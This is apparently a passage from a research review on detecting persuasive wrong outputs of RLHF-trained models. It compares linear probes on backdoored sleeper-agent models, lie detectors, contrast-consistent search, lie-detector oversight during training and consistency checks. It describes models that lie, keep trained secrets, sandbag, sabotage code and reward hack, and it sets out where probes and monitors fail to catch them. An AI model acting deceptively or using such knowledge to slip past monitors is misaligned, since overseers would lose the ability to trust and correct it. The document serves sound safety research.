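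MacDiarmid and colleagues found the same thing more directly with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the activations for coding questions, the top component about 45% of the way through the network appeared to represent whether the trigger was present. Ordinary questions with different years hardly differed along it. The distinction was missing from the early layers and faded gradually towards the last one.

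This explains the probe's success but also makes it less impressive, because many methods would have worked with a signal this strong. MacDiarmid and colleagues warned that the backdoor training may have made the feature so visible, and that a model that became deceptive in some other way might not have it. That is plausible, because the training taught the model to respond to similar coding questions in opposite ways depending on one detail. An internal switch, already set by the end of the prompt, is an easy way to do that.

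The ablation on Claude 2 fits this explanation. It rules out that the recipe would find a difference in every model, and suggests that the difference appeared with the backdoor. One participant in the LessWrong discussion proposed testing this by training a sleeper agent with a penalty for activations that a linear probe can separate. If the model still defected reliably, a backdoor could work without the switch that probes detect, and the switch would be a side effect of the usual training method.

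### The test on unintended sophistry

Wen and colleagues used a similar method but tried to improve it by replacing the projection with a one-layer neural network that converts a text's activations into a probability. They also searched over the layer to read, the learning-rate schedule and the form of regularisation (a restraint on the network's weights that discourages overfitting), and kept the settings with the best AUROC. The method worked well on the sleeper agent but was "not much better than random guessing" on their own model.

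They give the exact scores only in a chart, and elsewhere describe the result as no better than chance. They also don't specify which of their three trained models they probed, referring only to "our RLHF'ed model". It was probably the programming model, because their example of the responses to classify is correct and incorrect programs. If so, the objections that Chandna and colleagues raised to the training setup affect this result less, because they are much less serious for programming than for reading.

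Keeping the best score among many probe variants favours the probe. On a test set of 100 correct and 100 incorrect outputs, the AUROC of a useless probe would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04, and the best of 20 independent useless probes would score about 0.58 on average. The effect would be smaller in a real search because the variants resemble one another, but a best score slightly above 0.5 could still occur without any signal. The search makes the negative result stronger evidence against this kind of probe.

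### Different tasks for the two probes

Wen and colleagues mistakenly describe the earlier probe as detecting incorrect programs from the activations of the model's responses. MacDiarmid and colleagues read activations only on prompts. They labeled each prompt by whether it should trigger defection and did not label individual programs.

| | MacDiarmid and colleagues | Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
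| What the probe reads | The prompt, at its last token | The response |
| What it must separate | Prompts that trigger defection from prompts that don't | Correct outputs from incorrect ones |
| Visible cue in the input | The year, on a coding question | None |
| Model | Equivalent to Claude 2 | About 7 billion parameters |
| Result | AUROC of 99.3% | Close to chance |

Suppose a model writes two programs for the same problem, one right and one wrong. The prompt's activations are the same for both, so a probe that reads only the prompt, as the original did, must give both programs the same score. At best it could tell hard problems from easy ones. The original probe therefore could not have done the task that Wen and colleagues set, even if the model's activations clearly recorded its mistakes. They were right to read responses, but this meant that their experiment tested a new detector on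 a new task.

A probe on a sleeper agent only has to detect which of two modes is active, but the model trained with RLHF has no obvious second mode. The same reward applied to every programming problem, and whether a program was correct depended on the problem and on luck. If training made all of the model's outputs more persuasive, including the correct ones, persuasiveness would not distinguish wrong outputs from correct ones, and the probe would have to detect the error itself.

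A backdoored model presumably doesn't produce a vulnerability every time its trigger appears. A closer comparison could therefore have used only the sleeper agent's responses to 2024 coding questions and tested whether a probe could separate the vulnerable programs from the sound ones. The year would be the same in every case, so it wouldn't help the probe. MacDiarmid and colleagues did not run this test, so their 99.3% doesn't show how well a probe would do on it.

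### The missing ceiling

To find out whether a failed probe missed information that the activations do contain, researchers usually train a second probe directly on the labels of interest. In this case, they would label each of the trained model's programs correct or incorrect using the benchmark's tests, fit a probe to most of the problems and test it on the rest. Its AUROC would be a rough upper limit on what a probe of that type could achieve without such labels.

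Wen and colleagues do not report a ceiling. Their one-layer network might be one, but they don't specify its training data. The original contrast pair has only two texts, which is very little for training a network and choosing its settings. If they trained the network on correct and incorrect programs, its near-chance result is the ceiling and a strong finding. If they trained it on yes-or-no answers to generic questions, the result shows only that a direction for "not a helpful AI" does not pick out faulty programs. That would not be surprising, since a program can be wrong without being unhelpful in any sense the question suggests.

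The network may not have been a ceiling. Models make more mistakes on harder programming problems, so even a probe that registered only difficulty should do better than chance at predicting which programs are wrong. A probe trained on correctness labels would normally pick up difficulty whether or not the model had any internal sign of its own errors. A good ceiling experiment would therefore compare correct and incorrect programs written for the same problem.

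The experiment would also need to include the model from before RLHF, because U-Sophistry results from that training. Suppose a probe trained with correctness labels scored 0.75 on the starting model and 0.55 on the trained one. Training would then have made errors harder to find inside the model as well as in its output. If the probe scored 0.75 on both, the signal would have survived training, and the generic probe would have missed it. If it scored 0.55 on both, the probe would have been bad at finding programming errors in general, and the failure would have had little to do with sophistry. Wen and colleagues report no result for the starting model, so all three possibilities remain open. A low score could arise because the model doesn't know its program is wrong.

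### Whether induced misbehaviour is a poor benchmark

The premises of Wen and colleagues' argument are not equally strong. Good evidence shows that a probe can catch sleeper agents, at least for the models that Anthropic built. It is disputed whether the trained model shows U-Sophistry, though the case is stronger for the programming model. The claim that the same method fails on this model is only partly true, since both the method and the task had changed.

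Even so, the result shows that a high score on backdoored models is not enough to show that a detector can find U-Sophistry. A family of probes did very well on a sleeper agent but badly on wrong outputs from a model trained with an ordinary reward. A developer who chose a detector because of its sleeper-agent score would have had no protection against those outputs.

The explanation for this failure is less certain. Wen and colleagues suggest that U-Sophistry "can be inherently different" from I-Sophistry. But a probe reads only activations, which depend on the model's weights and input, not on what the developers intended. If intended and unintended sophistry produce different activations, it must be because they tend to come from different kinds of training, and the obvious difference here is the trigger.

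Researchers could check this by deliberately fine-tuning a model to write subtly wrong programs on all prompts, which separates the intention from the trigger, and running the probe on it. If the probe failed there too, induced misbehaviour would be a good benchmark as long as it had no trigger. Some existing experiments partly test this. MacDiarmid and colleagues cite earlier work on "quirky" models, fine-tuned to make systematic errors when a keyword appeared. Probes could predict the true answer even when the model's output was wrong, so they could tell truth from falsehood, as a detector of U-Sophistry must. But the models had learned to give wrong answers on cue, and presumably still represented the right ones.

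Results from a single method also can't show that a benchmark is useless. Benchmarks mostly serve to rank methods, so a sleeper-agent benchmark is useful if the detectors that do better on it also do better on U-Sophistry. Checking this would take perhaps a dozen detectors, each scored on both kinds of model. Sleeper agents might still be useful as a minimum test, because a detector that misses an obvious backdoor is unlikely to catch anything subtler. Even this is uncertain, because a detector that can find faulty programs could still miss a backdoored program that passes every test but has a security hole.

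In AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger explains that the sleeper agents project studied the consequences of a dangerous behaviour once it exists, while a later project, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, studied when such behaviour would emerge. The sleeper agents were not designed to test detectors. Researchers who want to study a behaviour's consequences can install it by any convenient method, but in a test of detectors the method matters because it may leave traces that a detector can find.

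MacDiarmid and colleagues said it was an open question how their probes would behave on naturally deceptive models, and that creating such models safely in the lab was a priority. When someone raised Wen and colleagues' result in the LessWrong discussion, the reply was that the probe work was "just a single datapoint" about the sleeper agents. The criticism applies less to MacDiarmid and colleagues than to anyone who cites the 99.3% as evidence that probes can detect deception in general.

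### Probe tests since 2024

Researchers have continued to test detectors largely on behaviour they induced themselves. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) presents an output-based detector that measures how far the meaning of a response has drifted from safe examples and checks whether the model still answers planted questions consistently. On a publicly available sleeper agent with 8 billion parameters, it caught 85% of the bad cases with no false alarms and an overall accuracy of 92.5%. These figures imply that half of the test cases were bad. The drift measure would probably miss a wrong program that closely resembles a right one, because such a program has, almost by definition, not drifted far.

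*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* is closer to the task that Wen and colleagues set, because its probe scores each token of the model's response and averages the scores. But the training examples pair statements made under instructions to be honest with statements made under instructions to be dishonest. In one example, a model told to play a dishonest person says that the blue whale is the largest animal on earth. The statement is true under either instruction, so the probe learns to recognise the effect of the instruction, which is absent when a model makes an honest mistake.

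Recent probes cover a wider range of misconduct. Zhou, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) report an average AUROC of 0.935 across five misaligned behaviours, about as good as a strong language model acting as judge, with few false alarms on harmless traffic. The score is more persuasive because the benchmarks were unlike the training data, but the misbehaviour in them may still have been prompted. The behaviours they test include covert code sabotage and strategic sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. Neither category covers a program that fails because the model never learned to handle the difficult cases.

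The closest thing to a direct comparison is the gap between instructed and uninstructed deception in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. This result is consistent with Wen and colleagues' conclusion and doesn't depend on their disputed models. But it has the same weakness as the sleeper-agent comparison, because an instruction to deceive is a cue in the input, much like the year in the sleeper-agent prompts.

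## Lie detectors and whether the model knows its answer is wrong

Wen and colleagues reported that their probe scored near chance. It may have missed an internal sign of error, or there may have been none. Research on lie detectors is relevant to both possibilities, although little of it concerns U-Sophistry directly.

### Lies, gaps and false beliefs

A persuasive wrong answer can be a lie, a gap or a false belief. A model lies when it represents its answer as wrong and gives it anyway. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses much the same definition. It doesn't require an intention to deceive, but the model must hold the contrary belief in the same context in which it makes the false statement. The answer reflects a gap when the model lacked the information or ability to work out the truth and produced something plausible instead. It reflects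 a false belief when training has led the model to represent the wrong answer as right.

A model can produce the same text for any of three reasons. The model that called the Belphins aliens may have represented them internally as robots and argued for aliens because that argument was easier to write. Its input may have lacked the part of the story that settles the question. Or training may have changed which answer it internally represents as correct, along with its output.

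A lie detector can catch a wrong answer only if the answer is a lie. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a model whose training data end before some event. If the model answers a question about the event wrongly, it is mistaken rather than lying, so a detector should not be expected to flag the answer. The paper also describes false statements made by reflex. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice may have learned only to respond to the name, without representing its answers as false. A lie detector may then have no more to detect than it does when the model lacks the relevant information.

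False beliefs raise the same difficulty. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) claims that probes generally miss models whose misconduct agrees with their beliefs. Wei and colleagues trained model prosecutors that got worse at recognising invented claims as training went on. This is roughly what we would expect to observe if the models were drifting from lying towards holding false beliefs.

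The mixture of cases limits the score that even an excellent lie detector can get. Suppose a share $k$ of a model's wrong outputs are lies, and the detector separates lies from sound outputs with an AUROC of $A$. If the remaining wrong outputs look to the detector just like sound ones, its AUROC for finding wrong outputs is

$$kA + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-k).$$

A perfect lie detector would score only 0.65 if 30% of the model's errors were lies. A poor score is also hard to interpret. By the same formula, a good detector ($A = 0.9$) on a model that rarely lies ($k = 0.125$) scores 0.55, and so does a nearly useless detector ($A = 0.55$) on a model that lies every time it is wrong.

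### Latent knowledge and the argument for probes

The hope that a model's activations contain truths missing from its output is older than the term U-Sophistry. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined a model that predicts what cameras will show, and a planner that looks for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras. The prediction model might then "know" about the tampering even though the cameras would not show it. Latent knowledge is information of this kind, and eliciting it means getting the model to report it.

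The simplest way to elicit it is to ask, but a model trained on human approval may have learned to give the answer that people find convincing. A probe avoids the model's own report. For it to catch U-Sophistry, four things have to be true:

1. The model works out the truth.
2. The truth is readable from its activations.
3. The data used to train the probe pick out truth, and not something that merely accompanies it.
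4. The probe still works on cases that nobody can label.

### Whether the model works out the truth

Working out a good deal of truth helps models do well in training. In the abstract of his talk *Eliciting latent knowledge*, announced by Gerlach, Christiano gives the example of a video model that may infer the positions and speeds of objects to predict the next frame. He suggests that eliciting knowledge would be very useful even in the most straightforward cases, where there is little doubt about what the model knows.

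But a model can't infer an answer that its input doesn't determine. The reading policy in the 2024 experiment saw only the opening of each story, and by GPT-4o's estimate at most 14% of those openings determined the answer. On the other questions the policy couldn't have known the right answer, so no probe could have found it. This is an inference from the setup, since nobody has published a test of it on that model's activations. If lies made up at most 14% of the wrong answers, then by the formula above a perfect lie detector would have an AUROC of no more than 0.57.

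The true limit could be somewhat higher, because an opening that does not settle a question may still make one option more likely. A policy that makes up a quotation might also internally represent that the words are not in the text it received, even if it cannot tell which option is right. A probe could then detect the invented quotation even though it could not detect a wrong answer.

The trained policy's accuracy is consistent with it not knowing the right answer, but doesn't prove it. With two options, a model that usually knew the answer and argued for the other one would be right much less than half the time. The trained policy was right about half the time, as it would be if it were guessing. But it also tended to favour one letter, which could have produced the same score whatever it knew.

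For the programming policy, the inference is much weaker. Even by the higher of Chandna and colleagues' two figures, the code shortened only about 35% of the problem descriptions, so the policy usually saw the whole problem. Its errors could still reflect gaps in ability, since a model with 7 billion parameters will fail to solve many algorithmic puzzles. The policy is also unlikely to have lied by writing a wrong program when it could write a correct one, because correct programs always earned full marks. The exception is when the correct program was too long for the output limit.

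Even if the policy could not solve a problem, it may still have represented its program as one that would fail on difficult inputs. This weaker kind of knowledge would be enough for a probe to detect. The missing ceiling experiment could help to show whether the policy had it.

### Whether the truth is readable

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known early attempt to read truth from activations. The researchers were worried about errors that human evaluators can't detect, so they developed a method that needs no human labels. The method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

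CCS turns each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, one answering "yes" and one answering "no". It records the model's activations on both and subtracts the average for each answer, so that the probe can't simply detect which word comes last. It then fits a probe that gives each text a probability of being true, $p^+$ for the "yes" text and $p^-$ for the "no" text, by minimising the average of

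$$\left[p^+ - (1-p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to nearly 1. The second is small when at least one of them is near 0, so a probe can't minimize the loss by giving 0.5 every time. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$, whereas one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, but left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on most of those datasets. CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after correcting for any bias towards one label. A probe trained with correct labels reached 83.7%, so the activations contained much information that CCS did not recover.

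In one of their tests, which resembles lying, they put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, which encourages a model to continue the pattern. Most of the models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. In this case, at least, the activations still separated right answers from wrong ones when the output had become less reliable. Mallen and colleagues' "quirky" models, mentioned earlier, later provided similar evidence.

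Both results come from questions the model could otherwise answer. They show that the truth can remain in the activations despite a bad prompt or a fine-tuned habit, but not that it can be found there when the model has failed to solve a problem.

More recent evidence suggests that lies are easier to detect in more capable models. Cooney and colleagues prompted 31 models, with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, to lie about trivia they could answer correctly, and tested lie detectors on them. Every type of detector did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. Even after much tuning, however, their best single-layer detector that did not read the model's written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.91 on GLM 5.1, one of the strongest models in the study. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest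 answers passed, so 0.5 is chance.

### Whether the probe has learned truth or a correlate

Features other than truth can also minimize the CCS loss, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. For any feature $h$ that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, such as whether the question mentions an animal, a probe can output $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero, the same as for a perfect truth probe.

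The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that CCS will find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested CCS on real data with distracting features added. They asked a model whether film reviews were positive or negative, and ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of its probes perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

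In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict what Alice thought instead of what the review said. When the prompt described her views only in general terms, nearly half of the CCS probes still learned to predict her opinion on the questions it applied to.

CCS removes the difference between "yes" and "no", then finds the most prominent remaining feature. The method assumes that this feature is knowledge, but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that it may not be.

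The Alice result is worrying for detecting U-Sophistry. Training on human approval encourages a model to represent what an evaluator will believe, and this representation may become more prominent than the model's representation of what is true. A probe that had learned the evaluator's opinion would match the truth on easy questions, where evaluators are right, but would label every persuasive error as true. Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods to have similar trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of someone it simulates.

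Correct labels would quickly expose a probe that detects bananas instead of truth, but they can't separate truth from human belief unless the training data include questions on which people are confidently wrong and the researchers know it. Such questions are available wherever there is an answer key and a record of human mistakes. The 2024 experiment produced both, so the wrong answers that people approved would be useful training data for a probe.

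Probes for deception have a related weakness, because their labels often come from instructions. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on statements made under instructions to be honest or dishonest. Smith and colleagues question whether following such an instruction is deception. They cite an example from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, in which the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must assure the President that a facility is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer included stage directions about its posture and steady voice. The model seems to have been writing fiction, and inventing dialogue for a character isn't lying to the reader.

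Prompts can also change a model's beliefs. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. In contrast, Gemini dropped the roles it was given in MASK almost every time they asked. They suggest that the prompt had changed what Gemini believed about itself. A benchmark would record "I am Qwen" as a lie, even though Gemini may have believed it.

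### Whether the probe carries over to cases nobody can label

A developer can check a probe only on answers that someone already knows to be true or false, and then has to trust it on the rest. It therefore matters how well probes generalize from one kind of case to another, and recent results are not encouraging.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false alarm rate, but Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the published code. The method averages a probe's scores over the tokens of a response, so the threshold should be the average score that only 1% of harmless responses exceed. The code instead set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all responses. With the threshold corrected, the share of lies caught on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. The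 corrected threshold was stricter, so the original one must have flagged more than 1% of harmless responses.

*Liars' Bench* (2025), a collection of tests by Kretschmar and colleagues, includes prompted lies and lies from models fine-tuned to lie. Cooney and colleagues report that detectors scored near chance in many of its settings, but also found problems with its labels. In one setting, the test counts a model as lying if it answers a question about dangerous science correctly in harmless contexts and incorrectly when the user states a harmful purpose. Another language model disagreed with the answer key on 34% of the answers labeled as lies from Llama 3.3 70B, and on 13% of those labeled honest. The checking model also makes mistakes, but if it is even roughly right, some of the answers labeled as lies were true.

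A model fine-tuned to say something false may have come to believe it, or may only be reciting it. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) argued that its fine-tuned models had kept their knowledge, because they also lied when asked questions that were not in the fine-tuning data. This is a fair point, since a model can't be reliably wrong on new questions with two possible answers unless it has some information about which answer is right. But that information need not be active as a belief when the model answers, and the argument doesn't apply to the many fine-tuned liars that state one fixed falsehood.

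Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available fine-tuned models and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. One model, for example, was supposed to secretly believe that its user was female, but on new questions it assumed a male user 23% of the time.

They therefore trained 13 models of their own, each to hold a secret and deny it. One believed that its user was female, one invented academic citations on AI safety and one deliberately failed at mathematics in English. These models reason in writing before they answer, and the researchers kept only training examples in which the reasoning stated the secret. They then tested some of the models on unfamiliar tasks that depended indirectly on the secret. When asked to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, a model that believed its user was female used the feminine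 form of the adjective. Versions based on the newer of two Qwen models acted on their belief about the user's gender in 78% of such cases.

The researchers tried three detectors that did not read the reasoning. The first was a version of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe. In the second, from *How to Catch an AI Liar*, the model answers 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie, and the detector looks for a pattern in the probabilities of its answers. For the third, the Did-You-Lie probe, the researchers developed their own method. They ask the model "did you lie in the last message?" and read the activations at its yes or no, so the probe can detect a lie even if the model denies it.

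| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The Goldowsky-Dill probe's AUROC of 0.75 means that it still ranked a lie above an honest answer three times out of four. But the researchers had set its threshold on ordinary requests, and a balanced accuracy of 0.52 means that this threshold was nearly useless for the trained models. If the false alarm rate had stayed at 1%, the probe would have caught about 5% of the lies. A better threshold might recover some of the loss, but choosing one requires labelled lies of the new kind.

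To test whether fine-tuning had caused the drop, Cooney and colleagues put the secret about gender in an ordinary model's prompt instead. The Goldowsky-Dill probe and the unrelated-questions method were still near chance, so they failed on this kind of lie whether the secret came from fine-tuning or the prompt. The Did-You-Lie probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning had weakened it.

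A language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained liars, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favours this method because the researchers had selected for reasoning that stated the secret. Smith and colleagues had pointed out a similar circularity. To prove that a model is lying, researchers must first show what it believes, which is itself a form of lie detection. Proven lies are therefore ones that some method can already detect, and detectors may do worse on other lies.

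The tests also don't closely match U-Sophistry. In the invented-citations test, the detectors had to catch the model denying, when asked, that it made up citations. They did not have to find the false citations in its answers. A model that had learned to invent references through training on human approval might have no secret policy to deny.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, but may still be useful as one auditing tool among several. The lower standard of usefulness in auditing is arguably the right one for U-Sophistry. An operator who wants to find wrong programs doesn't need to prove that the model lied, and could use a detector that responds to guessing or general misbehaviour, as long as it flags the right outputs. But the operator has to test the detector on wrong outputs, because success at catching lies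 would be little evidence that it can flag them.

### Lie detectors used during training

A detector could also be used earlier, to stop training from rewarding deception. In 2025, Cundy and Gleave proposed a method for this called Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD), and *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* tested it on larger models.

The developers first train a probe on responses labelled truthful or deceptive. When they later collect preferences between pairs of responses, the probe checks each response. A cheap evaluator, who is easy to fool, scores the responses that pass, and an expensive one, who usually recognises deception, scores those the probe flags. The developers convert these scores into preferences and train a reward model on them in the usual way. The probe has no other role, which reduces the pressure on the language model to learn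 activations that evade it.

In the experiments, fixed numbers stood in for the evaluators. A truthful response was worth 1, a lie that passed the probe 2, and a flagged lie −1. The probability of preferring the lie to the truthful response followed from the difference, through the same function $\sigma$ that turns reward differences into preferences in RLHF:

$$\sigma(2-1) \approx 0.73, \qquad \sigma(-1-1) \approx 0.12.$$

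A lie won about three in four comparisons if the probe missed it, but only about one in eight if the probe detected it. Whether training encouraged honesty therefore depended on how many lies the probe detected.

When the probe was set to catch 99% of the lies in the training data, undetected lies fell from 34% of the finished model's responses for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. The researchers ran few experiments at the largest size, but the trend at this setting holds without them. A variant that penalised every flagged response, and so needed no expensive evaluator during this stage, did about as well.

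An undetected-lie rate of 14% is still high for a probe that caught 99% of the original lies. If it had caught the same proportion of the finished model's lies, at most 1% of responses would have been undetected lies. Part of the gap may come from the evaluation, which used a different threshold, fixed across all runs, and relied on GPT-4o to identify deception. But training also rewards lies that get past the probe, so their share of all lies should grow.

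In one such lie, a model advising an activist had information that her personal data had leaked to the company she was protesting against. When asked how the protest was going, its answer covered police patrols and counter-protesters but left out the leak. The probe scored this evasion 0.0009 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly lower than the 0.0043 it gave a fully truthful answer from another run.

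Better probes only partly explain why larger models did better. Larger reward models were, if anything, more likely to favour undetected lies at the looser probe settings. The researchers think the larger models' lower rate of deception before reinforcement learning outweighed this tendency.

The method is sensitive to distribution shift, a mismatch between the probe's training data and the data it is later used on. The researchers' summary of *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* compares probes set to catch 90% of lies. A probe trained on the right kind of data wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest responses from Llama and 1.9% from Qwen. Probes trained on other datasets wrongly flagged 3.7% to 14% of honest responses from Llama and 43% to 67% from Qwen.

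Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 responses are lies. At a false alarm rate of 0.3%, the probe would send about 93 responses to the expensive evaluator, nearly all of them lies. At 43%, it would send 477, more than 80% of them honest, and would save only about half the cost of checking everything.

A similar mismatch arises when developers train the probe on other models' text and then use it to judge their own model's writing. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe then flagged more than half of truthful responses at the strictest settings. Developers would therefore need labelled lies from their own model on their own task, and these are hardest to get on tasks where evaluators are most easily fooled.

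All of these results concern lies as defined above, or something close to them. Each test prompt contains the fact that the deceptive response conceals or contradicts, so the model always has the truth available. The researchers note that a monitor reading only the text could easily spot the deception and would do better than a probe. The experiments therefore don't test probes where they would be most valuable, which is when the truth is inside the model but not in the text.

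They also don't test what happens when a model trained in this way makes a persuasive mistake without representing it as one. A probe that responded only to lies would let the mistake through to the cheap evaluator, who would probably approve it. Training would then keep rewarding persuasive mistakes while punishing lies, so most of the errors left in the finished model could be ones that no lie detector can find.

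## Consistency checks and cross-examination

A consistency check can catch errors that a model does not represent as errors. The checker asks the model several related questions and tests whether the answers contradict each other. If they do, at least one is wrong, and the checker can establish this without an answer key. The method misses wrong answers that are consistent with each other, and the 2024 experiment suggests that training on human approval makes such answers more common.

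### What a contradiction proves

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the general form. They take inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ that stand in some relation $P$, which people can verify, and a relation $Q$ that the correct answers to such inputs must satisfy. A model $f$ is consistent if, for all inputs,

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) \implies Q(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n)).$$

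Whenever $P$ holds, the correct answers satisfy $Q$. If the model's answers don't satisfy $Q$, at least one of them is wrong, but the check doesn't identify which. Satisfying $Q$ doesn't show that the answers are correct, because many sets of wrong answers satisfy it too.

Suppose a model gives an event a 70% chance of happening and a 45% chance of not happening. If $p$ is the right probability on the available evidence, the model's two errors add up to

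$$|0.70-p| + |0.45-(1-p)| \;\ge\; |0.70+0.45-1| = 0.15.$$

The model is therefore off by at least 15 points in total, whatever $p$ is. A model that answers 70% and 30% passes the check, but if the right probability is 5%, it is off by 65 points on both questions. A violation shows that the error is at least a certain size, but passing the check doesn't limit how large the error can be.

The proof also depends on the consistency relation being valid. Two paraphrases of a question should get the same answer, but if the rewording slightly changes the meaning, two different answers could both be right. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand and concede that they may have missed some bad ones.

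### Chess, bail and forecasts

Fluri and colleagues chose tasks on which people can't easily judge individual answers. One was evaluating chess positions with Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays at a superhuman level and scores positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). If a position has no pawns and no castling, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who is winning. In 0.6% of 200,000 random positions of this kind, the engine's scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25. In a position from a master-level game, the engine put Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a move, then put it at 0% after Black played that move.

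Such failures were rare, but a genetic algorithm that looked for contradictory positions found up to nine times as many severe failures as random sampling did. Giving the engine eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

In the legal task, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects and to altered versions of them with better or worse criminal records. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail to the original suspect but granted it to a version with a worse record. This low rate is not evidence of good judgement, since a model that refused bail to everyone would score 0%. Fluri and colleagues suggest that the few facts in each case made it easy for the model to apply a simple rule, and simple rules are mostly consistent whether or not they are fair.

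The language models did much worse at forecasting. The table gives the share of cases with a strong violation (above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1). For the last column, the researchers told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question first and answer both together.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, told to consider the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
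| Paraphrases get the same answer | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Sports records and running totals move in one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% | Not tested |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The instruction nearly eliminated failures on the check it targeted, but failure rates on the other two checks rose slightly. Fluri and colleagues treat this as only a small piece of evidence, but it suggests that fixing one kind of contradiction may not make a model consistent in general.

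### Whether consistent forecasters are accurate

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended this work to ten checks and asked whether consistency predicts accuracy. To put all ten on one scale, they treated a model's probabilities as market prices and measured how much a trader could be certain of earning from the contradictions. For an event priced at $a$ and its negation at $b$, the guaranteed profit is

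$$V = -2\ln\!\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)\,b}\right).$$

At prices of 70% and 45%, the trader would move the market to about 63% and 37% and gain 0.024 whatever the outcome. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure, which is roughly the profit from prices of 50% and 60%. The measure is stricter near certainty. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points off 100%, but they give a profit of 0.057.

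By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the better reasoning models, failed the negation check on more than half of the questions. Among the forecasters tested, those with fewer violations tended to have better Brier scores (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome), but the relationship varied greatly between checks. For a check on conditional probabilities, the correlation was 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. For the negation check, it was 0.60 on the website questions and −0.36 on the news questions, where forecasters that passed more often were, if anything, less accurate.

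These correlations compare whole forecasters, and may partly reflect better models being both more consistent and more accurate. Detecting U-Sophistry is harder because it requires finding the wrong outputs of a single model. A check could rank models well and still fail to find those outputs.

A forecaster can also pass some checks without knowing anything. One that answers 50% to every question passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks, as Paleka and colleagues point out. It fails the conditional check, which requires the probability of $A$ times the probability of $B$ given $A$ to equal the probability of both, because $0.5 \times 0.5$ is 0.25, not 0.5. This may partly explain why the conditional check was more informative.

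Paleka and colleagues then built a forecaster that replaced GPT-4o-mini's answers with the trader's corrected prices. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but it did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks. They warn that a model trained for consistency could learn to score well on consistency checks without forecasting any better.

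Later evidence shows that training a model to agree with itself can strengthen a fault as well as weaken it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) applied five consistency training methods to versions of Llama 3.1 8B with known faults. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, rose by 19.8% in the base model but hardly changed in the instruction-tuned one. Reward hacking fell by about 15% in both.

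### Cross-examination by another model

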